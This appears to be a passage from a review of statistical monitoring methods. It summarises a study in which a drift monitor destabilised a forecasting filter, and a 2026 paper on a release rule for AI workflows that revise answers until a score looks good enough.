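The response to the alarms made the filter perform worse. On the weather data, the filter without a monitor had one brief episode of large errors. With the monitor, alarms came every five to ten steps during that episode and kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. For one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. For the other two, the filter became unstable in all six runs, though it had stayed stable in all 45 runs without the monitor. Further tests traced the instability to one part of the response, a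 partial reset of the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty. When the correct values arrived 96 steps late, as they would in real use, the filter stayed stable, but its total error was still higher than without the monitor. Even on artificial data with real drift, the filter adapted more slowly with the monitor in all three runs.

The one component that did work limited how far a single unusual value could move the filter, though it was not claimed to be statistically valid. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the traffic data with isolated spikes, the filter's error rose by 373% without protection and by 11% with only this component active.

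They recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor should report how often it fires on clean data, test the actual implementation on data for which the null hypothesis is true, and check for dependence. These tests should be as long as the deployment. They also recommend evaluating the alarm and the response separately, so that the benefit of one does not hide harm from the other. Their study covers a single configuration, so it shows that the failure can be complete but not how common it is. Zero alarms in 60 test runs is only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

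*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for cases where exchangeability cannot be assumed. It covers programs that write an answer, have it scored, and revise it until the score looks good enough. Repeated attempts can eventually give a wrong answer a high score, so the null hypothesis is that the task is beyond the program's ability. The method ranks each new score against a collection of high-scoring wrong answers and releases an answer only when the combined evidence reaches 1/α. If the task is beyond the program's ability, the probability of releasing an answer is at most α, provided that scores on such tasks, given all earlier attempts, tend to be no higher than those in the collection. Operators can make this assumption easier to satisfy than exchangeability by filling the collection with especially high-scoring wrong answers, but they have to rebuild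 it whenever the program or its tasks change.
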